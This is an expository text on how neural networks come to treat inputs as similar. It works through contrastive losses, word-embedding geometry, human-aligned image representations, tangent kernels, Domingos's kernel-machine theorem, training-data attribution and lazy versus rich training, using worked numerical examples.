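The choice of partners determines what the network should ignore. Suppose we have pictures of a red circle, a blue circle, a red square and a blue square. We can pair them by shape, so that the red circle's partner is the blue circle, or by colour, so that its partner is the red square. In either case, the network should push the other two pictures away. The table gives the loss, with τ = 1, for representations that record shape alone, colour alone, or both equally.

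| What the representation records | Loss when partners share a shape | Loss when partners share a colour |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.24 | 2.24 |
| Colour only | 2.24 | 0.24 |
| Shape and colour equally | 0.86 | 0.86 |

In the first row, all circles are at one point and all squares are at the opposite point. When partners share a shape, each picture's cosine is 1 with its partner and −1 with each of the others, so the loss is log(1 + 2e⁻²) ≈ 0.24, the lowest possible value. A representation that also recorded colour would separate the two circles and raise the loss. If partners share a colour instead, the loss is lowest when the representation drops shape, even though the pictures and the architecture are the same.

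A common way to pair photographs without labels is to alter one image twice, for instance by cropping it and shifting its colours, and treat the two results as a pair. This trains the network to give little weight to position and colour, so it may recognise cars well but judge the ripeness of fruit badly. Another method pairs each image with its caption. Details that captions seldom mention then do little to help the network match the two.

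The formula also gives close comparisons the most influence on training. For example, with a temperature of 0.2, a partner at cosine 0.8 and two other images at cosines 0.6 and 0, the exponentials are e⁴ ≈ 54.6, e³ ≈ 20.1 and e⁰ = 1. The partner therefore has a probability of 0.72, and the loss is 0.33. The gradient pushes away the image at 0.6 about 20 times as strongly as the image at 0. Once two images are far apart, moving them slightly closer or further apart hardly changes the loss. A network can therefore become very good at telling similar things apart while the loss barely constrains how it arranges broadly different things.

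### Words that occur together

The training signal for a model of text can come from the text itself, without labels or pairs supplied by hand. Word-embedding methods such as word2vec give each word a list of numbers, called its embedding, and adjust these numbers so that words that often occur near each other have embeddings with large dot products.

Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that a pair of nearby words, drawn at random from the text, consists of words i and j, and let Pᵢ be the overall frequency of word i. If two words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, measure the departure from this with a matrix called M*:

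M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

An entry of M* lies between −2 and 2, and is zero for unrelated words. It is 2/3 for two words that occur together twice as often as chance would predict, and −2/3 if they occur together half as often as chance would predict. For moderate values, the entry is close to log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ), a long-established measure of word association called pointwise mutual information.

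Earlier work by some of the same researchers had shown that training word2vec comes close to minimising

Σᵢⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ − M*ᵢⱼ)²

where wᵢ is the embedding of word i. In other words, training looks for points whose dot products reproduce M*. With only d numbers per word, it usually cannot reproduce the whole matrix, and the best approximation is a standard result of linear algebra. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue. The best embeddings use the d eigenvectors of M* with the largest positive eigenvalues. The first coordinate of word i is entry i of the first eigenvector times the square root of its eigenvalue, the second coordinate comes from the second eigenvector in the same way, and so on. Rotating all the embeddings together changes none of the dot products, so the solution is unique only up to a rotation.

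Four seasons are enough to see what this does. Suppose each season has similarity 1 to itself, 0.2 to its two neighbours and −0.4 to the opposite season:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Autumn | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Winter | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by the list (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (1.4, 0, −1.4, 0), so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.4. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) has the same eigenvalue. The other two eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.2.

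With two numbers per word, the embeddings use the two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1.4. We first rescale each eigenvector to length 1, which divides its entries by √2, and then multiply by √1.4. This puts spring at (0.84, 0), summer at (0, 0.84), autumn at (−0.84, 0) and winter at (0, −0.84). The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, although the table contains only pairwise similarities.

The dot products are 0.7 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbours and −0.7 for opposites, which is only roughly right. A third coordinate, from (1, 1, 1, 1), is 0.5 for every season and adds 0.25 to each dot product. This improves the fit but does not help tell the seasons apart. A fourth coordinate makes the fit exact.

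### Months, years and places

The circle appears because the similarity of two seasons depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so shifting every season by one place leaves the similarity table unchanged. Any matrix with this symmetry has sine and cosine waves as its eigenvectors, and the waves come in pairs with equal eigenvalues. If the pair with the largest eigenvalues is the slowest, completing one cycle per year, the first two coordinates trace a circle. Faster waves add ripples in further dimensions.

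Karkada and colleagues checked whether real text has this symmetry. They computed M* for the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia, using about 2.7 billion words of text. How often two months occurred together depended mainly on the interval between them, and the embeddings of the months formed a circle. "May" was out of place because the word has another meaning, so they left it out when they computed the axes of the plot.

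Years do not repeat in a cycle, so the theory predicts that their embeddings form an open, curved line, as those of the years 1700 to 2020 do. The line has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that how often two years occur together no longer depends only on the interval between them. For the 48 contiguous US states, the leading coordinates vary slowly across the map, as they would if nearby states occurred together more often than distant ones. The theory also explains how a weighted sum of embedding coordinates can recover a year or a latitude. The coordinates behave like waves of different frequencies, and a sum of such waves can approximate a straight line.

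The researchers then looked for the same shapes in Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. They gave it short phrases such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the representation at the last word. The months again formed a circle and the years a curved line. In both Gemma and EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that produces representations of whole texts, the leading patterns for the states resembled the predicted map.

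The agreement was imperfect, partly because Gemma splits numbers into digits and so gave years with the same last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, similar representations. Its strongest pattern for the states separated names that it splits into two pieces, such as New York, from the rest, and the researchers removed this pattern before making the comparison. For the months, however, Gemma could use the surrounding phrase to distinguish the meanings of "May", and the distortion of the circle faded in later layers. Word embeddings can't make this distinction because they give a word the same position wherever it occurs. The mathematics covers only word embeddings. Language models show a similar structure, plausibly because of the statistics of the text that both kinds of model learn from, but there is no proof of this.

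### A circle without its own data

In the most surprising test, Karkada and colleagues set every entry of M* for a pair of months to zero, as if the months occurred together exactly as often as chance would predict. The paper's abstract instead describes removing all sentences in which two months occur together. They ran this test only on word embeddings. With 1,000 numbers per word, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely followed the similarities that the researchers had deleted.

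The missing information was available from other words. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". The circle remained when the researchers reduced the vocabulary to the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words, but not when they used the number words "one" to "seventeen" instead.

To see how this works, we can add four words to the season example, one for each season: "blossom", "beach", "harvest" and "ski". Their similarities to each other and to the seasons follow the table above, so "ski" has similarity 1 to winter, 0.2 to autumn and spring, and −0.4 to summer. We then set all similarities among the seasons to zero, including each season's similarity to itself. The largest eigenvalue of the 8×8 matrix is about 2.27 and again occurs twice. Its two eigenvectors place the seasons on a circle of radius 0.56, in calendar order, with the four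 other words on a larger circle around them. The seasons end up in order because each has to be in the right place relative to the other words.

This depends on the embeddings having few dimensions. If they had as many dimensions as there are words, they could reproduce the deleted entries as zeros, and the circle might not appear. With few dimensions, training keeps only the strongest patterns, and the seasonal pattern is strong because it affects so many words. In the researchers' model, the eigenvalues for the time of year grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the number of deleted entries stays fixed at 12 × 12 = 144. So a network can learn that two inputs are similar even if the data contain no direct evidence of the similarity.

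### Where networks and people disagree

Networks trained on labels, pairs or text learn different similarities, and these may not match what people mean by similar. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, compared networks with people on an odd-one-out task. People saw three images and picked the one that did not belong. For each network, the researchers computed the dot product between the representations of each pair of images, treated the pair with the highest value as the match, and counted the remaining image as the network's choice. Random choices would agree with people's a third of the time.

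The Levels test set has three kinds of question. Coarse questions use images from broadly different categories, fine questions use images from within one category, and boundary questions test whether the network can tell where one category ends and another begins. The correct answer is the one that most participants gave. Individual people give that answer well under 100 per cent of the time, so a network can give it more often than they do.

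| Kind of question | Agreement among people | Networks before further training | Networks after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| Fine | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Boundary | 89.2% | 82.0–93.7% (classifiers and image–text models) | up to 93.2% |

A vision transformer trained on class labels had the lowest coarse score, 36.1 per cent, which was barely better than guessing. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits because the images had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Classifiers did well on boundary questions, however. Doing well on these and poorly on coarse ones is roughly what one would expect from a training signal that records only whether two images have the same label. The low coarse score does not show that the transformer had undergone neural collapse, since its last-layer geometry could be irregular and still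 fail to match people's judgements.

Networks trained on other signals also did worse than people on the coarse questions. DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, scored highest among them, at 57.4 per cent. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two language models that also take images, scored about the same as the better vision networks or slightly higher, so they still did worse than people despite having learned from text as well.

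To change the networks' similarities, Muttenthaler and colleagues used an existing set of 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from 12,340 people. The answers covered only 1,854 images, too few to retrain a large network directly, so the researchers used them to fit a single linear transformation of the representations of a large vision model, the teacher. A penalty kept the transformation close to a simple rescaling, so that images that were already close neighbours mostly stayed so. On held-out questions, the teacher's answers matched people's 61.7 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated maximum of 66.7 per cent.

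The teacher then answered ten million new questions about ImageNet photographs, and the other networks trained on these simulated human judgements. For each question, the teacher used a softmax over the similarities of the three pairs to give the probability that each pair was the best match. The loss measured how far the network's probabilities were from the teacher's. This is close to a contrastive loss, except that the teacher gives each pair a degree of match instead of the loss using a fixed matching pair.

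ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so three images drawn at random nearly always come from three different classes. The researchers instead sorted the images into 500 clusters by the teacher's representations, and built each question from two images in one cluster and a third from another. The broad groupings in the teacher's representations therefore became part of the training signal through both the questions and the answers.

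Afterwards the networks agreed with the majority on the coarse questions more often than individual people did. Images of the same basic kind generally moved closer together, images from the same broad category moved somewhat closer, and images from different broad categories moved apart. For example, images of lizards moved away from those of plants and towards those of other animals. The networks' uncertainty also became more like people's. On coarse questions, its correlation with people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

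The new similarities also helped with other tasks. The researchers gave each of several networks one labelled example per class and tested it on ten image collections. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose for every network, by up to 9.5 percentage points. It seems the original training signals left out relations between categories that matter in practice, and that a fairly small amount of human data could restore some of them.

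Human judgements are still only one possible weighting of properties. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that these judgements vary between individuals and cultures, and contain contradictions that a technical system may do better not to copy. Their networks also assign each pair of images one fixed similarity regardless of context, whereas people can judge a zebra to be more like a horse when comparing animals and more like a barber's pole when comparing stripes.

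## How training on one example changes answers on others

Training a network on one photograph of a lizard also changes the scores it gives to other photographs. Similarly, in the XOR network with one wrong output weight, correcting the output for (1, 1) also changed the outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0). The size of these changes depends on how similar the inputs are, by a measure that one can calculate from the parameters before the training step.

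### The tangent kernel

For a network with a single output number, f(x; θ), let ∇f(x) be the gradient of that output, not of the loss, with respect to the parameters θ.

Suppose a training step uses only the example xᵢ, and let ℓᵢ′ be the rate at which the loss on xᵢ rises with the output for xᵢ. For a squared error (f − t)², this is 2(f − t). By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is ℓᵢ′∇f(xᵢ), so gradient descent changes the parameters by −ηℓᵢ′∇f(xᵢ). A small parameter change Δθ changes the output for any other input x by about ∇f(x)·Δθ. Putting these together gives

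change in f(x) ≈ −η · ℓᵢ′ · K(x, xᵢ), where K(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x)·∇f(xᵢ)

The function K is the tangent kernel. If K(x, xᵢ) is large, a step that raises the output for xᵢ also raises the output for x. If it is zero, a small step on one example leaves the output for the other almost unchanged. If it is negative, the two outputs move in opposite directions. When a step uses several examples, their effects add up.

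A single unit, f(x) = a·ReLU(w·x), is enough to show how K depends on the parameters. The entry of ∇f(x) for a is ReLU(w·x), and the entries for w are a·x if w·x is positive and zero otherwise. So if the unit is on for both inputs,

K(x, x′) = (w·x)(w·x′) + a²(x·x′)

and if it is off for either of them, K is zero. Let a = 1, x = (1, 0) and x′ = (0.8, 0.6). With w = (1, 0), the unit is on for both inputs, and K = 1 × 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. With w = (−0.5, 1), w·x is −0.5, so the unit is off for x and K = 0. The inputs have a cosine of 0.8 throughout, but they are similar under one setting of the parameters and unrelated under the other.

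We can check the formula by setting w = (1, 0) and training on x with a target of 1.5. The output for x is 1, so ℓ′ = −1, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the formula predicts that the output for x′ rises by 0.16. The step changes a to 1.1 and w to (1.1, 0), which raises the output for x′ from 0.8 to 0.968, a rise of 0.168. With a learning rate of 0.01, the predicted rise is 0.016 and the actual rise is 0.01608.

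The same calculation applies to the XOR network with the wrong weight. Only (1, 1) had an error, so the full training step was a step on that example alone, with ℓ′ = 0.5 and η = 0.1.

| Input | K with (1, 1) | Predicted output after the step | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 12 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 5 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The prediction is worst for (0, 1) and (1, 0) because hidden unit h2 is exactly at its threshold for these inputs. The training step switches h2 on, but the prediction doesn't account for this because it uses the gradient from before the step.

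### Gradients as a measure of similarity

In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) propose this influence as a general measure of how similar two inputs are for a given network. They use the cosine between ∇f(x) and ∇f(x′) to remove the effect of gradient length. For the single unit with w = (1, 0), this cosine is 0.88. They prove that, in a network with one output and an ordinary last layer, two inputs with a cosine of 1 must have the same output.

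Inputs with the same output can have different gradients. Network A returns 0 for both (0, 0) and (1, 1), but the cosine between their gradients is only 0.22. Even (0, 1) and (1, 0), which share a hidden representation, have a cosine of 0.75 instead of 1, because they reach the hidden layer through different weights. A training step on one moves the output for the other only three quarters as far, so further training can separate them again.

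The tangent kernel is closely related to the dot products between representations. The gradient entry for a weight is the activation it multiplies, times the effect that the unit it feeds has on the output. The kernel therefore adds up products of activations from every layer, and activations that affect the output more count for more. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, so two images can have similar gradients even if the same pattern appears in different places.

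Charpiat and colleagues developed the measure to explain a surprising result with satellite images. They trained networks to align the images with maps of buildings, using examples in which the maps were misplaced. After three rounds of training and realigning the training maps, the median error fell from 18 pixels to 3.5, far below the error in the original examples. Adding more noise to the examples and retraining gave about the same result.

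Their explanation starts from the end of training, where the gradient of the loss is zero. For squared error, taking the dot product of this gradient with ∇f(xᵢ) gives

Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − tⱼ) K(xⱼ, xᵢ) = 0

The errors of the examples around xᵢ, weighted by their similarity to xᵢ, cancel out. If many similar examples have targets with random errors, the network outputs something close to the average target, which removes most of the noise. From the measured similarities, the researchers estimated that averaging reduced the noise to about 2 per cent of its original size. The nearest neighbours of an image patch usually showed the same kinds of buildings and vegetation, though for some the resemblance was not clear to a person.

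Training can give an example with few neighbours almost any label without changing the network's other outputs, so the network can memorise the label whether or not it is correct.

### Very wide networks

The tangent kernel normally changes as the parameters do, but in one limit it stays fixed. Consider a layer of m units like the one above, with output

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x)

and all the parameters drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. Its tangent kernel is the average of the m single-unit kernels. For (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), many units contribute zero and others contribute a lot, but as m grows the average settles at 0.73, whichever random values we draw. For any two inputs of length 1 at an angle φ, the limit is

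K = (sin φ + 2(π − φ) cos φ) / 2π

Training barely changes this value when the number of units, m, is large. Each parameter moves by an amount proportional to 1/√m, and its effect on the output is also scaled by 1/√m, so it contributes about 1/m to the change in the output. Added across all m units, these contributions produce a change that doesn't shrink as m grows, even though no single unit has changed much. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the tangent kernel in 2018 to study this limit.

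With K fixed, training becomes a problem that one can solve exactly. For squared loss and small steps, the trained network is

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where f₀ is the network before training and the coefficients αᵢ are the ones that make the formula fit every training example. This is kernel regression, a method much older than modern deep learning. Suppose f₀ is zero and the only training example is (1, 0), with target 1. The output for (0.8, 0.6) is then 0.73. If we add a second example, (0, 1) with target 0, the coefficients become 1.03 and −0.16, and the output falls to 0.66.

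This limit has helped researchers predict test error from the architecture and the data, but Simon and colleagues call it unrealistic in important ways. The hidden representations hardly change, which is known as lazy training, and the theory often overestimates how much data a real network needs. Other ways of scaling a wide network let its representations change. Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a smaller set of examples) comes close to the fixed-kernel case.

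In *Gradient Kernel Regression*, Calder (2021) computed the tangent kernel of a convolutional network at its random starting parameters, rescaled it to a cosine, and used it in a regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. The regression was about 99 per cent accurate, while the network started at 50 per cent and matched the regression only after training. Calder suggests that the kernel's success may come entirely from the architecture, but telling 1s from 7s is an easy task, and the experiment used only 1,000 training images. In a second test, on birds and cats, most of the network had already been trained on other photographs, so that test provides little evidence about networks with random parameters.

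### Domingos's theorem

Outside this limit the kernel changes at every step, and one has to add up its effects over the whole of training. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, does this for infinitely small steps. If s is training time and K_s is the tangent kernel at time s, the output for x changes at the rate −Σᵢ ℓᵢ′(s) K_s(x, xᵢ). Integrating from the start of training to the end gives

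f(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ ℓᵢ′(s) K_s(x, xᵢ) ds

Domingos then defines the path kernel as P(x, xᵢ) = ∫ K_s(x, xᵢ) ds and rewrites the result as

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ P(x, xᵢ)

Here aᵢ is minus the average of ℓᵢ′ over training, with more weight on the times when K_s(x, xᵢ) was large. The equation has the form of a kernel machine, a model that stores training examples and computes its output for a query as a weighted sum of the query's similarities to them.

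He takes the theorem to mean that the weights of a deep network are "a superposition of the training examples", meaning a weighted sum of their gradients. He also argues that the theorem casts doubt on the common view that deep learning works by discovering new representations of the data.

In plain gradient descent, every step adds multiples of the training examples' gradients to the parameters, so the final parameters are the initial ones plus a weighted sum of gradients. These gradients are taken at thousands of different parameter settings, and the separate terms cannot be recovered from the total. The sum also does not store the examples in the ordinary sense, because the inputs generally cannot be recovered from it.

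The comparison with kernel machines is weaker because the coefficients aᵢ depend on the query x. In an ordinary kernel machine, each training example has one coefficient for all queries. Suppose training has two stages of length 1, with ℓᵢ′ = −1 in the first and −0.1 in the second. Query p has a tangent kernel of 1 with xᵢ in the first stage and 0 in the second, and query q has the reverse. Both have a path kernel of 1 with xᵢ, but the example raised the output for p by 1 and the output for q by only 0.1, so no single coefficient gives both results. Domingos acknowledges this but replies that the coefficients still play a similar role to ordinary example weights. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, say more carefully that the network's rate of change at each moment is exactly a kernel machine, and that the trained network is the accumulation of these changes.

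Domingos's doubt about representations also relies on treating the kernel as if the designer had fixed it. He says that deep learning uses predefined features, "namely the gradients of a predefined function". The formula is predefined, but its gradients depend on the parameters, as the change from K = 1.6 to K = 0 in the single unit shows. Training sets those parameters using all the examples, so the similarity between x and xᵢ depends on the other training examples too. A plain look-up method compares the query with each stored example by a rule chosen in advance, whereas a network whose kernel changes during training also learns how to compare them, which is much of what people mean by learning a representation.

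### Steps of finite size

Real training takes finite steps, so the theorem holds only approximately. Courtois and colleagues show that the error is at most proportional to the sum of the squared learning rates over all steps. In one of their experiments, with 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, this sum is 1, so the bound alone does not guarantee a close match.

*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) removes the error by averaging the query's gradient along the straight line that the parameters follow during a step. The training example's gradient is held fixed at its value at the start of the line, because the step used that gradient. In the single-unit example, the dot product of the two gradients rises from 1.6 at the start of the step to 1.76 at the end. Its average is 1.68, and 0.1 × 1.68 = 0.168, exactly the change in the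 output for x′.

On handwritten digits, the calculation closely matched the trained network's predictions when this average was approximated with 200 points per step, but matched them poorly with one point per step, as in earlier versions. The calculation also requires the parameters from every training step, so it is a way to study small networks and would need a very large amount of computing resources for large ones.

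The exact version generally gives a separate kernel machine for each training step. For classifiers, Bell and colleagues combine these into one by treating the log-probabilities as the network's outputs. Cross-entropy is then minus the output for the correct class, so its derivative with respect to that output is always −1 and the coefficients stay constant. The kernel now accounts for the changing error, because the gradient of a log-probability shrinks as the probability approaches 1. Their kernel also has to treat training inputs and queries differently, even when the two are identical.

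### Does the theorem limit extrapolation?

Domingos also uses the theorem to explain why networks often fail on inputs far from their training examples, a known weakness of kernel methods. Courtois and colleagues tested the idea on the task of filling in a shape from its outline. A simple exact solution is to move along each row of pixels, counting the outline pixels passed, and fill in whenever the count is odd.

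A U-Net trained on 10,000 shapes produced outputs that overlapped 99.8 per cent with the right answer on new shapes of the same kind. The overlap fell to 51 per cent on a much more complicated shape, so the network had evidently not learned the counting rule.

The researchers then tried rows of 128 zeros and ones with an architecture designed to express the rule. When its layers were wide enough, the network learned the rule from rows containing ten ones, and its error on rows containing twenty was about 10⁻⁷. Narrower versions never reached the solution unless they started close to it, even though some could express it. Training also failed when the researchers enlarged one of the convolutions. Courtois and colleagues conclude that their results support Domingos's view that networks interpolate between known examples.

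The theorem does not explain these failures, because it also applies to models that extrapolate well. Suppose we fit f(x) = wx to examples with inputs between 0 and 1 and targets 2x. Training finds w = 2, so the model is also right at x = 1,000. This model is a kernel machine with K(x, x′) = xx′, and Courtois and colleagues show that the finite-step formula is exact for linear models like this one. Extrapolation depends on how the kernel behaves far from the data. Some kernels fade to zero with distance, while those of ReLU networks can keep growing. That is why the network fitted to x² continued as a straight line outside its interval, which would have been right if the target were linear.

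The optimiser also affects generalisation. In a related task, networks trained by plain gradient descent lost accuracy outside the training set when the rows had more than two ones. Switching to Adam fixed this, but Courtois and colleagues could not derive a version of the theorem for Adam.

The kernel does not necessarily make a network's method easy to understand. Researchers studied a network that correctly decided whether the middle of a row lay between two ones, for all 2,016 possible inputs. Under the rescaled tangent kernel, the most similar inputs were those with exactly one of their two ones in the same position. The researchers found it very hard to work out anything more about the method from the kernel alone.

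### Tracing an output to training examples

If we can calculate how much training on xᵢ changes the output for x, we can look for the training examples most responsible for that output, which is called training-data attribution. Developers use it to find the source of a factual claim or a toxic reply, and to choose data for further training.

*Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) outlines the main methods for measuring how a training example affects a model's answers. TracIn takes the dot product of the loss gradients of a training example and a test example at several saved stages of training, multiplies each by the learning rate, and adds them up. For a single output, each dot product is K(x, xᵢ) times the two loss derivatives, so TracIn is a coarse version of the sum in Domingos's theorem. LESS, which selects fine-tuning data, uses cosines instead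 of dot products. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example, using the curvature of the loss to account for how the remaining examples would move the parameters. Data Shapley scores each example by its average contribution over many subsets of the data.

These methods measure somewhat different things. Suppose the training set contains two identical examples and a very wide network fits both. Removing either one leaves the trained network's answers unchanged, because the network must still fit the other. But TracIn gives each a nonzero score, because both contributed to the training steps. Data Shapley splits the credit equally between them.

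The most direct way to check an estimate of an example's influence is to retrain the model without that example, but this usually takes too much computation for language models. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a narrower check. They left an example out of a single training step, repeated all later steps, and measured the change in the loss on a test example. They ranked examples by this measured change and compared the result with the estimated ranking. The comparison used rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are the same and 0 when they are unrelated.

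The standard estimate tracks how leaving out an example affects later training steps, but it assumes plain stochastic gradient descent. Most language models are trained with AdamW, so Deng and colleagues derived a version for that optimiser. The table gives the rank correlations for two small language models.

| Model and training | Learning rate | Estimate assuming SGD | Estimate for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
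| GPT-2, further training on Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, further training on Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning on instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning on instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Matching the estimate to the optimiser improves it a lot, but even the better estimate ranks examples poorly for Llama at the higher learning rate. The remaining error comes mostly from treating each step as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps, so estimates tend to be worse for examples used early in a long training run. Both models are tiny by current standards, and these figures don't directly measure how well attribution works across the full training of a large model.

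The other obstacle is storage. For a model with a billion parameters, the gradient of one example is a billion numbers, which take up about two gigabytes at two bytes each. The gradients of a million examples would take up about two petabytes. Most methods therefore compress the gradients or compute them for only a small part of the model's parameters.

Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, train a small separate network to reproduce the rankings that gradient cosines would give. It scores training examples 35 times faster than computing gradients on the original model, and is competitive with gradient methods at filtering toxic text and tracing facts. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, start from the output instead. They briefly train the finished model to make a text it generated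 more likely or less likely, and measure how the loss on each training example changes. Because the tangent kernel is symmetric, K(x, xᵢ) = K(xᵢ, x), the effect of a step on the output can indicate something about the effect of a step on the training example. They report better results than earlier methods on measures of influence.

Two examples can have a high score because they share an answer format, even if they don't involve the same knowledge or skill. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, and structured text, so that they could vary the task and the format independently. Across eight language models, sets of examples from different benchmarks with the same format had an average gradient cosine of about 0.4, after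 a correction for noise. The same benchmark in two different kinds of format had a cosine of about zero.

Kim and colleagues found the same bias in data that LESS had selected from a pool of 270,000 examples. When the target was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, examples with letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. They also cite two consistent results from 2025. Chang and colleagues found that methods based on matching words remained competitive at tracing facts, and Tingyu Xia and colleagues found that LESS did no better than random selection from large pools.

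The gradients may still accurately predict the effect of a training step. A model that has just learned to answer with a single letter will probably do so on other multiple-choice questions, whatever their subject, and Kim and colleagues accept that data in a matching format often improves test scores. But the improvement is not evidence of a shared skill. Their experiments covered short question-and-answer examples of the kind used in fine-tuning, so the result may not apply to long documents from a model's original training data.

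Because these methods can disagree, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever method supports a claim they want to make about the influence of some data and ignore negative results from the others.

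## How training changes what the network treats as alike

In lazy training, the similarities between inputs stay close to what the architecture and random starting parameters produce. In rich training, the hidden representations adapt to the data, and the similarities change with them. The same architecture can train either way on the same data.

### What decides between lazy and rich training

A linear network with two inputs and four hidden units shows the difference. Units 1 and 2 read only x1, and units 3 and 4 read only x2. Each unit has an input weight w and an output weight a, and a fixed number α, the output scale, multiplies the total:

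f(x) = α(a1w1x1 + a2w2x1 + a3w3x2 + a4w4x2)

All the input weights start at 1, and the output weights start at 1, −1, 1 and −1, so the units' contributions cancel and the output is zero. The training examples are (1, 0) with target 1 and (0, 1) with target 0. Gradient descent in very small steps does not change the weights of units 3 and 4, because the output for (0, 1) already matches its target. It increases w1 and decreases w2, keeping their product at 1, until w1² − w2² = 1/α.

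| Output scale | w1 after training | w2 after training | Hidden-layer cosine of (1, 1) and (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.18 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 1.008 | 0.992 | 0.0001 |

Both trained networks compute the same function, returning x1 for every input. Before training, the cosine between (1, 1) and (1, −1) was zero. With the small output scale, the weights had to change a lot to produce the right output, and the two inputs became similar because they have the same x1. With the large scale, changing each weight by less than 1 per cent was enough, and the similarity did not change.

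Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, who coined the term "lazy" in 2019, demonstrated the effect with a student network trained to imitate a teacher network. Simon and colleagues reproduced the experiment in 2026. The teacher has three ReLU units and the student has 200. The inputs are pairs of numbers, so the weights into each unit can be drawn as an arrow in a plane. With an output scale of 0.1, the student's weights grew considerably and clustered around the directions of the teacher's three units. With a scale of 30, they hardly moved. The loss fell in both cases, so a falling loss is not evidence that the hidden units' weights have aligned with the directions that matter.

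The size of the initial weights has a similar effect. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight multiplies the output by four, so a small relative change in large weights is enough to correct the output. Larger initial weights therefore tend to shift training from rich to lazy.

The effect of width depends on how the designer scales the output. The wide layer in the previous section divided the sum of its units' contributions by the square root of the number of units. With 10,000 units, the divisor is 100, so raising the output by 1 requires each contribution to rise by only 0.01 on average. If the divisor is 10,000 instead, each contribution has to rise by 1 on average, and even infinitely wide networks can learn new representations. Simon and colleagues compare the first case to a material that stretches under a small force without changing its internal structure,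 and the second to a material under a force large enough to rearrange that structure.

### A network simple enough to solve

Rich training has no general formula like kernel regression, but exact solutions exist for deep linear networks. These networks have several layers and no nonlinear steps, so they can compute only what a single layer could. Depth still affects their training because the output contains products of weights. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) notes that this makes them a good model for studying how depth affects learning itself.

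*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) used such a network with two layers of weights, h = W1x and y = W2h. It built on their earlier paper, *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), which showed that these networks have long plateaus in error followed by rapid drops, much as nonlinear networks do in simulations.

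The simplest case has one pattern in the data, a link of strength s between one combination of inputs and one combination of outputs. The network represents it with a weight u into the hidden layer and a weight v out of it, so the strength it has learned so far is a = uv. For squared error and small steps, gradient descent gives

τ du/dt = v(s − a)
τ dv/dt = u(s − a)

where τ (tau) sets the unit of time and gets longer as the learning rate gets smaller. The product rule then gives

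τ da/dt = (u² + v²)(s − a)

The factor u² + v² is this network's tangent kernel evaluated between the input 1 and itself. If u starts at 0 and v at 10, the kernel starts at 100 and, for s = 4, ends at about 100.3. Because the kernel barely changes, training is lazy, and a approaches s at the same relative speed whatever s is.

If u and v instead start small and equal, they stay equal, and the kernel is 2a. It grows as the network learns the pattern, which speeds up the learning:

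τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

We can separate the variables and integrate from a starting value a0 to get the time needed to reach strength a:

t = (τ/2s) · ln[a(s − a0) / (a0(s − a))]

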